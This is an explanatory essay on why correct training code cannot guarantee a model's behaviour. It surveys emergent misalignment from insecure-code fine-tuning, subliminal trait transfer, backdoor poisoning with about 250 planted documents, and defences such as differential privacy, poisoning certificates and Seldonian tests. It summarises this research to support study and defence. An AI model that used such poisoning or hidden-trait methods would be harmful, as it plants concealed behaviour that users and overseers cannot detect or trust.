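Value iteration converges to the optimal values in both cases. The rewards cancel in the contraction argument, so the same proof covers both, and the error shrinks by the same factor of 0.9. Zhang's theorem for Q-learning also applies to both because its conditions don't restrict the sign of a reward. If the programmer wanted a but negated the rewards by mistake, the program still converges to the policy that is optimal for the negated rewards, because these theorems define "optimal" by the reward as written.

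## Why the same correct code can produce opposite behaviour

The one-weight trainer is a counterexample to the fourth premise of the argument from short code, that the behaviour people care about follows from correct training. The theorem that its weight after three steps is 0.875 times the label, whatever the label is, describes the training completely. For the input 1, the model returns 0.875 if the label was 1 and −0.875 if the label was −1. If a positive output makes a car brake and a negative one makes it accelerate, the two models do opposite things, even though the proof holds for both.

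A property that follows from the code alone must hold for every data set, so a single data set that leads to a violation shows that no proof about the code alone can establish the property. How much of the fourth premise still holds depends on how widely the learned behaviour can vary with the data.

### What networks can represent and what training can find

The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in several versions from 1989 onwards, is about what a network can represent. Take any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance above zero. A network with one hidden layer then has some setting of its weights that stays within the tolerance throughout the region, provided that the layer is wide enough and its activation function is not a polynomial. With ReLU and a single input, the construction is easy to see. The combination

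ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and is 0 everywhere else. Adding many narrow bumps like this one, each with its own height, can trace any continuous curve. The heights are weights, so the code is the same for every curve, and changing the sign of every height gives the opposite curve.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) note a similar result in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* for functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. If a computer can evaluate such a function in T steps, a network whose size grows no faster than T² can represent it. Neither result shows that training will find the right weights.

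The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, concerns inputs missing from the training data. Suppose there are three possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the training data contain the first two. Exactly two labellings fit the data, one with a 0 for the third input and one with a 1. If both are equally likely, any algorithm will predict the third label correctly half the time. For larger sets of inputs too, every learning algorithm gets half of the unseen labels right on average if all possible labellings are equally likely.

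Equal weighting is unrealistic. Real data have regularities, and learning algorithms succeed because their biases happen to suit those regularities. But the theorem does rule out a proof that a training procedure does well on unseen inputs whatever the data. Anyone who wants to prove good performance on unseen inputs has to assume something about the data, as Steinhardt did when he required the new data to come from the same distribution as the old.

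Abbe and Sandon's main theorem shows that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the input length n), then stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one example per step can train a network of polynomial size to practically the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The proof constructs a network whose gradient updates carry out the other algorithm's instructions. A single starting network can serve for every class that is learnable within a chosen limit, such as n³ examples and n³ units of computing time per example. The update rule and the starting weights then stay the same, and the data determine which function the network learns.

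Nobody trains networks this way, because the starting weights are specially designed, whereas practitioners usually draw them at random. The inputs and outputs are also bits, and each example includes two extra random bits. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a learning algorithm with SGD on such a network. They draw the theoretical conclusion that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints". For the fourth premise, this means that proving the gradient updates correct does not by itself exclude any efficiently learnable behaviour. A proof that excludes one must also use facts about the network, its starting weights or the data.

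### What undecidability rules out

Rice's theorem seems to offer a quicker way to dismiss the fourth premise, since no algorithm can decide for every program how it will behave. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued this way in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Suppose a checker could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then performs a harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker could decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible.

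That argument is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can receive any program in its input and simulate it. They conclude that no procedure can decide when to let the machine act.

The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives the usual answer to Rice's theorem, that engineers only need proofs about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They dismissed formal verification because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and they thought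 a machine built to solve problems like epidemics and poverty could not be restricted in that way. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

CSER is right about the logic, though its last point is less convincing now that coding agents routinely run programs that they or their users have just written. But a time limit removes the undecidability. If a program must stop within an hour, a precise simulation would show whether it performs the harmful act in that time. A controller can also refuse to run any program it cannot verify. This is consistent with Turing's proof, though it would block some harmless programs.

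A training run has a fixed number of steps, so it always ends. Anyone with the data, the random choices and enough computing power can execute it and examine the weights. If the resulting model takes exactly 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Checking them all would take an infeasible amount of computation, but it is possible in principle, so the model's behaviour on them is not undecidable. The fourth premise fails instead because the code does not specify the training data.

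### The same fine-tuning with different examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users had not asked for and did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate of such replies was 20 percent on eight questions the researchers had picked out afterwards and 6 percent on the 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the effect appears.

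Betley and colleagues ran two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure answers and changed only the stated reason for them, with users asking for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control led to broad misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that models trained on the educational data learned the same skill, writing insecure code about as often as the misaligned models do.

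Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the educational control can also produce misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data with seven random seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added wording that resembled the training requests, the rate rose to 7.1 percent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o's rate with the same wording was only 0.3 percent. The researchers also diluted the original insecure data with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string.

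*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects has the same effect as insecure code, with slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. It can also be hard to tell from the data which way a model's behaviour will shift. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted answers to the same questions, but both sets caused some.

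OpenAI runs the fine-tuning of its own models, so outsiders can keep the settings fixed but cannot inspect the code. Schreiber and Goldstein's tests on 12 open models avoid this problem and show a much less general effect. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code than on secure code with both random seeds tested. Three others did so with only one of the seeds. In the notation w = A(D, r), changing r alone changed the result for these three.

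Changing A could also be enough. With DeepSeek-V3.1, Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment after 8 of the 40 training steps, when the model had already acquired at least 93 percent of the coding skill it would learn. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried five ways of varying the learning rate during a run and found none that gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower training loss. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, since stopping early presumably means a higher loss. The number of steps can therefore matter as much as the examples, even though a program can execute either 8 or 40 steps correctly.

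### Traits in data that look meaningless

In those experiments, a careful reader of the data could at least have found the insecure code. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, such a reader could not find the problem. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data that seem unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the data picks it up.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal or person and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that was not a correctly formatted list. A fresh copy of the same model then trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists. As a control, another copy trained on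 10,000 lists from a teacher with no such instruction. In the most extreme case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 percent of its answers to questions about politicians, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 percent. For the panda experiment, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's lists from the control lists, and it did barely better than guessing.

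The effect varies by animal and by model. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teacher models that favoured those animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B, another small model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. It requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. Let the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ, and let the student take one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let J be the matrix of slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the outputs of the two models differ by JΔ, and the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its component in the teacher's direction has the sign of

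Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. If Δ came from a gradient step that lowered some loss, the student's step will not raise that loss, whatever inputs it trains on.

Suppose a model with two weights returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher's change Δ is (3, 1). On the input (1, −2), the teacher's and student's outputs differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves in the direction (1, −2). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's direction with Δ is 3·1 + 1·(−2) = 1, which is positive, so the student still moves in the teacher's direction overall. On the input (1, −3), the outputs agree and the student learns nothing. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would have differed from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ, and the argument would no longer apply.

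The theorem covers a single small step, so it does not establish what happens over a whole run, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whole runs on a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, yet it recognised 55 percent of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

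The student's gradient pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition, and on about a fifth of the steps it did not point that way. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. So for this network, the mechanism in the theorem seems to operate throughout the run.

In language models the effect depends heavily on the training settings. The experiments on open models mostly use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each. The rank of the correction limits how complicated it can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is strongest at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. With a teacher that preferred wolves,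 the student mentioned wolves in 1 percent of its answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512, compared with 9 percent before training. The preference also mostly vanished when the instructions before the questions differed from those used in training.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation, in which the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns to add a similar vector. The vector's effect on lists of numbers is specific to one model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes to a different one. Blank and colleagues also found that students pick up the trait when trained with ADAM but not with plain gradient descent. A few of the LoRA weights have very large gradients that mask the signal, and ADAM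 scales those gradients down.

These results show that two correct optimisers can give different behaviour on the same data. "Artifact" may be too strong a word for the effect, since Kitkana and Arora trained every weight of their network and still saw it.

### A few hundred documents

Changing a very small part of the training data can also change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Planting 100 documents was not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the larger models trained on far more text. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent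 of the training text.

The same program can produce a model with this backdoor and a model without it from two datasets that are more than 99.999 percent identical. Some training procedures provably limit how much any one document can affect the weights, but here a useful limit would have to cover the combined effect of 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples, rather than their share of the data, also mattered most in fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and the largest of the 72 models was small by current standards, so the figure of 250 may not apply to other behaviour or to frontier models.

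### The preferences of architecture and optimiser

Someone who accepts all these experiments can still defend a weaker version of the fourth premise. Data rarely single out one function, so the architecture and optimiser determine which of the possible functions the model learns. If they reliably favoured good behaviour, a proof about the code might establish good behaviour for all reasonable data.

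Gradient descent can favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. When the model with two weights is trained on the single input (1, 2) with the label 5, infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). For the new input (1, 0), the first pair predicts 5 and the second predicts 1. Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) with a small enough learning rate always converges to (1, 2), because every update is a multiple of the training input. More generally, when a linear model can fit its data exactly, gradient descent on the squared error from a start at zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

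Abbe and Sandon proved a preference that holds for far more complicated networks. It concerns parity functions, which multiply together an unknown subset of n input values, each 1 or −1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible inputs. The gradient averaged over all inputs therefore contains almost no information about which subset is correct, and a tiny amount of random noise is enough to hide it. For large n, noisy gradient descent on the full data cannot learn parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps with any network of polynomial size and any starting weights. SGD with one example at a time can learn them, given the right starting network, so the batch size alone can determine what a correct program is able to learn.

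The parity theorem applies to realistic architectures, but it only excludes functions that hardly anyone wants a model to learn. Abbe and Sandon conjectured a similar limit for networks with random starting weights and no added noise. Theorems about what training favours tend to apply only to idealised networks. In 2020, for example, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that a two-layer classifier of unlimited width separates its classes by the widest possible margin, in a suitable sense, if its training converges. Nobody appears to have proved that the usual training of a realistic language model favours honest answers over dishonest ones when the data allow both.

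One can prove that a randomly initialised network has no preference between exact opposites. The proof compares two networks that each compute their output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer and use the squared error as their loss. They start with the same weights, except that the weights in that sum have opposite signs, and they train on the same inputs with labels of opposite sign. Their outputs and errors therefore have opposite signs. The gradients for the weights in the sum do too, while the gradients for all the earlier weights are the same because two changes of sign cancel. After every update, the two networks therefore still give exactly opposite outputs.

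A network with one hidden neuron outputs v·ReLU(u·x). If u starts at 1 and v at 0.5, one training step on the input 1 with the label 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 changes u to 1.025 and v to 0.55, so the output is about 0.564. If v starts at −0.5 instead and the label is −1, u still changes to 1.025, but v changes to −0.55 and the output is about −0.564.

Programs normally draw starting weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so v = 0.5 and v = −0.5 are equally likely. Training is therefore exactly as likely to produce a function from one set of labels as to produce its opposite from the opposite labels. Any bias the optimiser has towards simple functions favours neither, because a function and its opposite are equally simple. Similarly, if someone exchanged the tokens for "yes" and "no" throughout a language model's training data, a model trained from random weights would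 be just as likely to learn the exchanged usage as the original. Fine-tuning breaks the symmetry because it starts from pretrained weights, which may well make one set of labels harder to learn than its opposite. Those weights depend on the data from earlier training.

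## Guarantees that hold whatever the training data

The data determine much of what a model does, but a programmer can write a training procedure that limits their influence. Suppose we add a line to the one-weight trainer that, after every update, raises the weight to −1 if it is below −1 and lowers it to 1 if it is above 1. The final weight then lies between −1 and 1 for every label, and so does the output for any input in that range. The proof uses no facts about the data. The theorem rules out large outputs, but the output for the input 1 can still be positive or negative, so the car may brake or accelerate.

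Researchers have proved more useful guarantees of this kind. Some hold for every data set, and others hold only under an assumption about where the data come from.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one record can change the result of a computation. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

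P(A(D, r) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′, r) ∈ S) + δ.

The probability is over the random choices r. S can be any set of weights, such as all those with which a model would recite a certain person's phone number. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. Randomness is essential because if a procedure always returned the same weights for the same data, and one record changed those weights, the inequality would fail for every δ below 1.

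Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an outcome has a probability of 0.1 percent when a certain record is absent. With the record present, the probability is at most e times as high, or about 0.27 percent. The inequality applies once for each record, so five records can raise the probability by a factor of at most e⁵, about 148, to roughly 15 percent. With seven records, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is useless. Differential privacy therefore prevents a model from depending heavily on any one record but lets it learn what many records have in common.

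The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the weights without using the training data again. A compressed copy of the model keeps the same ε and δ, and so does a version fine-tuned on other data, with respect to the original records. If a company releases two results from the same data, their combined ε is at most the sum of their individual ε values.

### How DP-SGD limits one example

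The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. Choose a batch by including each example independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately, and shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the total for each weight.
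4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. Work out ε and δ for the whole run from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

Suppose four examples have gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 30 for a single weight, and the clipping bound C is 1. Clipping shrinks the last gradient to 1, so the sum is 1.7, compared with 0.7 if that example were missing. Without clipping, the sum would be 30.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 makes totals of 0.7 and 1.7 hard to tell apart, but would do little to hide the difference between 0.7 and 30.7. The proof works for all data because clipping limits the size of any example's contribution to C.

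The accounting in the last step takes the most mathematics. Adding up a separate ε for each of 100,000 steps gives a total too large to be useful. Better theorems use the fact that each example is absent from most batches, and that the evidence from many independent noisy steps grows more slowly than the number of steps. These theorems apply only if the program chooses its batches at random, so they do not cover the many training programs that shuffle the data once and then take the examples in order.

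### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights as the largest open-weight language model that anyone had trained privately from the start. Its privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

Private training needs such large batches because the noise does not grow with the batch. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, which over a billion weights gives a noise vector about 19,000 times as long as the clipping limit C. The sum of 518,000 clipped gradients can be up to 518,000 times as long as C, but is usually much shorter because the gradients point in different directions. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the sum.

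With ε = 2, an outcome that has a probability of 0.1 percent when a sequence is left out of training has a probability of at most 0.74 percent when it is included. The guarantee covers single sequences, but people care about documents or persons. A long document fills several sequences. Most sources contributed each document to the training mixture fewer than three times, but some documents appeared up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a short document with seven copies, the guarantee limits the increase in an outcome's probability only to a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

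The value of δ also gives weaker protection than its small size suggests. The 13 trillion tokens of training text fill about 12.7 billion sequences. A procedure that published each sequence in full with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition and publish 1.4 sequences on average. DP-SGD does not fail in this way, but showing that requires knowledge of the algorithm as well as the values of ε and δ.

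Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with small edits. Every earlier Gemma model without private training had reproduced some of its training text. VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. This is better than the theorem guarantees for text with many copies in the training data.

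Training with this guarantee produces a weaker model. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019. The last two rows give average factuality scores for the models' writing, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| Test (percent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
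| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factuality on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factuality on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 must have causes other than privacy, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older architecture and recipe. The gap is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect if facts that appear in only a few documents are the hardest to learn privately.

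The guarantee rules out model behaviour that depends on one particular sequence, such as reciting a private letter that appears once. It does not rule out anything the model can learn from a few dozen sequences. Setting ε = 2 is far too weak to limit the effect of the 250 planted documents that were enough for a backdoor.

### Noise that fails to hide anything

The DP-SGD theorem is about the algorithm A, so it applies to the weights only if the code draws the noise that A specifies. Even small errors in the noise can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some mutation plus random noise, and the true number is 40 or 41 depending on whether one person is in the data. If the machine could produce only multiples of 0.4 as noise, a count of 40 would lead to results such as 40.4, 40.8 and 41.2, and a count of 41 to results such as 40.6, 41 and 41.4.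 The two lists never overlap, so every published number would reveal whether that person was included. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that floating-point noise has similar gaps, which are much finer but which an attacker can still use.

Other implementations have broken their guarantee through mistakes in the algorithm. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) mentions errors in versions of the Sparse Vector Technique, a common method for answering a long series of questions about whether a quantity exceeds a threshold. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues trained many models with a published program for private training, some with a chosen example and some without, and could tell the two groups apart more reliably than the program's stated ε allowed. Such an audit can show that a guarantee is false, but not that it is true.

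SampCert, built by de Medeiros and colleagues, replaces floating-point noise with whole-number noise. Adding whole-number noise to 40 or to 41 gives the same set of possible results. More than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean establish, among other things, that SampCert's samplers draw from exactly the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions. The proof that Gaussian noise protects privacy needed Fourier analysis, which Lean's Mathlib library already contained. The verified samplers run in Amazon Web Services' differential privacy service, and the Gaussian sampler was faster than an earlier unverified implementation.

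The argument from short code works well for samplers, because a sampler is short, a formula specifies what it should do, and a proof rules out errors that tests would easily miss. But SampCert's samplers supply only the noise. A verified version of VaultGemma would also need proofs about the clipping, the choice of batches and the accounting. Sinha and colleagues took the clipping and the accounting from existing software libraries, wrote their own code to choose the batches, and report no formal proof of any of the three. The random numbers also have to stay secret, because anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and subtract it.

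### Certified robustness to poisoning

The owner of a data set may worry that somebody has tampered with a few examples. A poisoning certificate proves that no attacker could have altered a particular prediction by changing up to k examples. It covers one data set and every version of it with up to k examples changed, whereas differential privacy covers every data set.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes certificates against data poisoning by replacing each weight with an interval. Each interval initially contains only the starting weight. For every batch, the method bounds the gradient of each example over all the weights in the current intervals. It then assumes that the attacker changes the k most damaging examples, and moves the ends of each interval accordingly. After the last update, the intervals contain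 every set of weights that an attacker could have caused. If all those weights lead to the same prediction, the prediction is certified. Training has to clip gradients, as DP-SGD does, to cover attackers who may insert any example.

The one-weight trainer shows both the method and its main weakness. In this example, each batch contains four examples with x = 1 and label 1, and the attacker can change one label per batch to any value from −1 to 1. The average label then lies between 0.5 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update replaces w with w − 0.5(w − average label).

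| Update | Weights an attacker can cause | Interval from the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.44 to 0.88 | 0.06 to 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.47 to 0.94 | −0.31 to 1.72 |

After four updates, the weight is positive whatever the attacker does, but the method can no longer certify that it is. The weight appears twice in the update. To compute the lower end of the interval, the method uses the smallest possible weight for the first occurrence and the largest for the second, although both occurrences have the same value. Each update therefore multiplies the interval's existing width by 1.5, although the actual update halves it.

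The bounds are also looser in a network because the method picks the k worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. They also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers. Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a meaningful result. A larger batch dilutes the changed examples, but k is a limit per batch, and the certificate assumes no other limit on how many examples the attacker changes over the whole run.

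The tested networks were small. One predicted household electricity use with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. Another, for medical images, had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons, and only that last part was trained on scans an attacker might have mislabelled. Each batch contained 3,000 scans of the suspect type. The attacker had to mislabel about 600 of these before the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this training. The analysis typically took less than twice as long as the training.

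Deep Partition Aggregation, a simpler method, gave stronger certificates in its own paper's comparison on handwritten digits. It divides the data into thousands of separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A changed label affects only the model whose part contains it. If 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for one digit and 1,200 for another, each changed label can shrink the lead of 600 by at most two, so fewer than 300 changes cannot alter the result. The proof treats each model as a black box, so it would hold for networks of any size. The drawback is having to train and store 3,000 models, each trained on only a tiny part of the data.

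The worst-case effect of data poisoning can be computed exactly for very small problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) express the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem and pass it to a solver. The models had one linear layer and were trained on 80 to 320 examples. On one data set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was the worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. The exact method improves on earlier interval methods, which certified an accuracy of 0 percent in all of these experiments, but nothing suggests that it could handle a language model.

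*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) also uses weight intervals to certify what would happen if someone withdrew their data, and to reduce the noise needed for private predictions. If the intervals show that no single record can change an answer, the system needs less noise to protect the people in the data.

A certificate proves that an attacker within the stated limit cannot change a particular prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, since the original data may be bad even without tampering. Certificates from weight intervals also apply to only one random seed and one order of the data, so changing either requires a new certificate.

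### Seldonian algorithms

The guarantees so far limit how the data influence the model. Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues presented in 2019, guarantee a requirement that the user states, such as a maximum rate of failure. The name comes from a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software that carries out the procedure:

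1. Divide the data into two separate parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate model by any method.
3. Test the candidate on the other part, and compute an upper bound on its true failure rate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the requirement, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound can come from Hoeffding's inequality. If n held-out samples are independent draws from the distribution the model will meet in use, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true failure rate is at most

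observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here δ is the accepted risk of error, not the δ of differential privacy. Suppose the candidate fails on 100 of 5,000 samples, a rate of 2 percent, and the user wants 95 percent confidence. The square root is 0.017, so the true failure rate is at most 3.7 percent. The algorithm would return the model if the user's limit were 4 percent. With a limit of 3 percent, it would return no solution, and passing would take about 15,000 samples with the same failure rate.

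This guarantee applies to the learned weights and requires no proof about the training. Even if the candidate comes from a buggy framework, a poisoned data set or a network that nobody understands, a model with too high a failure rate has at most a 5 percent probability of passing the test. Only the test has to be correct, and it consists of a few lines of arithmetic plus the code that recognises a failure. That makes it a much better target for a short proof than the training stack.

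The proof requires that training never uses the held-out samples. If the program trains another candidate after a failed test and tests it on the same samples, each attempt has its own chance of passing by luck. With a 5 percent bound on each attempt, the bound for twenty attempts can reach 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The 5 percent limits the chance that a bad candidate passes, not the share of returned models that are bad. If nearly every candidate is bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

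In an example by Hoag and colleagues, a model predicts house prices in artificial data and has to be similarly accurate in two postal districts. Ordinary linear regression always violated this requirement, while the Seldonian model never did. However, the Seldonian model was less accurate, and the algorithm found no solution until it had about 1,000 data points.

The guarantee requires the samples to resemble what the model will meet in use, so it holds for every data distribution but not for every data set. A model that fails 10 percent of the time can pass if somebody selected easy held-out samples, or if randomly drawn ones happen to be unusually easy, which is very unlikely. It can also pass if users ask different questions from the ones in the test. The models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on diluted insecure code would have passed a test with standard questions, although they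 gave misaligned answers far more often when asked for a different format. Seldonian algorithms exist for cases where training and deployment data differ, but they need some description of how the two can differ.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses requires about three million samples with no failures, even with a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. A Seldonian test rules out a high average failure rate under known conditions, but not failures too rare to appear in the samples or failures that an attacker can trigger at will.

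### Generalisation bounds for language models

A generalisation bound predicts performance on new data from performance on the training data, so it needs no held-out samples. The obstacle is that training chose the model because it does well on those data. One can pay for this by counting how many bits it takes to describe the model. If L bits are enough to describe it in a code fixed before training, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true failure rate is at most

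training failure rate + √((L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With L = 0 this is Hoeffding's inequality again. The extra term arises because the bound must hold for all possible models at once, so each model with an L-bit description gets only a fraction 2^−L of the accepted risk. If the model in the last example had failed on 2 percent of 5,000 training samples and needed 1,000 bits to describe, the bound would rise from 3.7 to 28 percent. Bringing it back to 3.7 percent would take about 1.2 million samples.

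A network with billions of weights takes billions of bits to write down, and for a long time this made such bounds vacuous, meaning no better than what one knows without any data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights, but the models had to be compressed so heavily that they generated poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) treated each token as a data point instead of each document. The larger number of data points allowed milder compression and extended the bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that people used in practice.

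Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained with the amount of text that makes the best use of a given computing budget, about 20 tokens per weight. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new text is

C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C.

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is close to L·ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. The loss is computed on slightly smoothed predictions, which give every token a nonzero probability.

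The best recent values come from describing a model by its training instead of its weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a student model proposes pieces of text, and a teacher model that trains on real data picks the ones the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the code and the list of picks can repeat the student's training exactly. The list is short because a pick takes few bits to record when the student and the teacher nearly agree.

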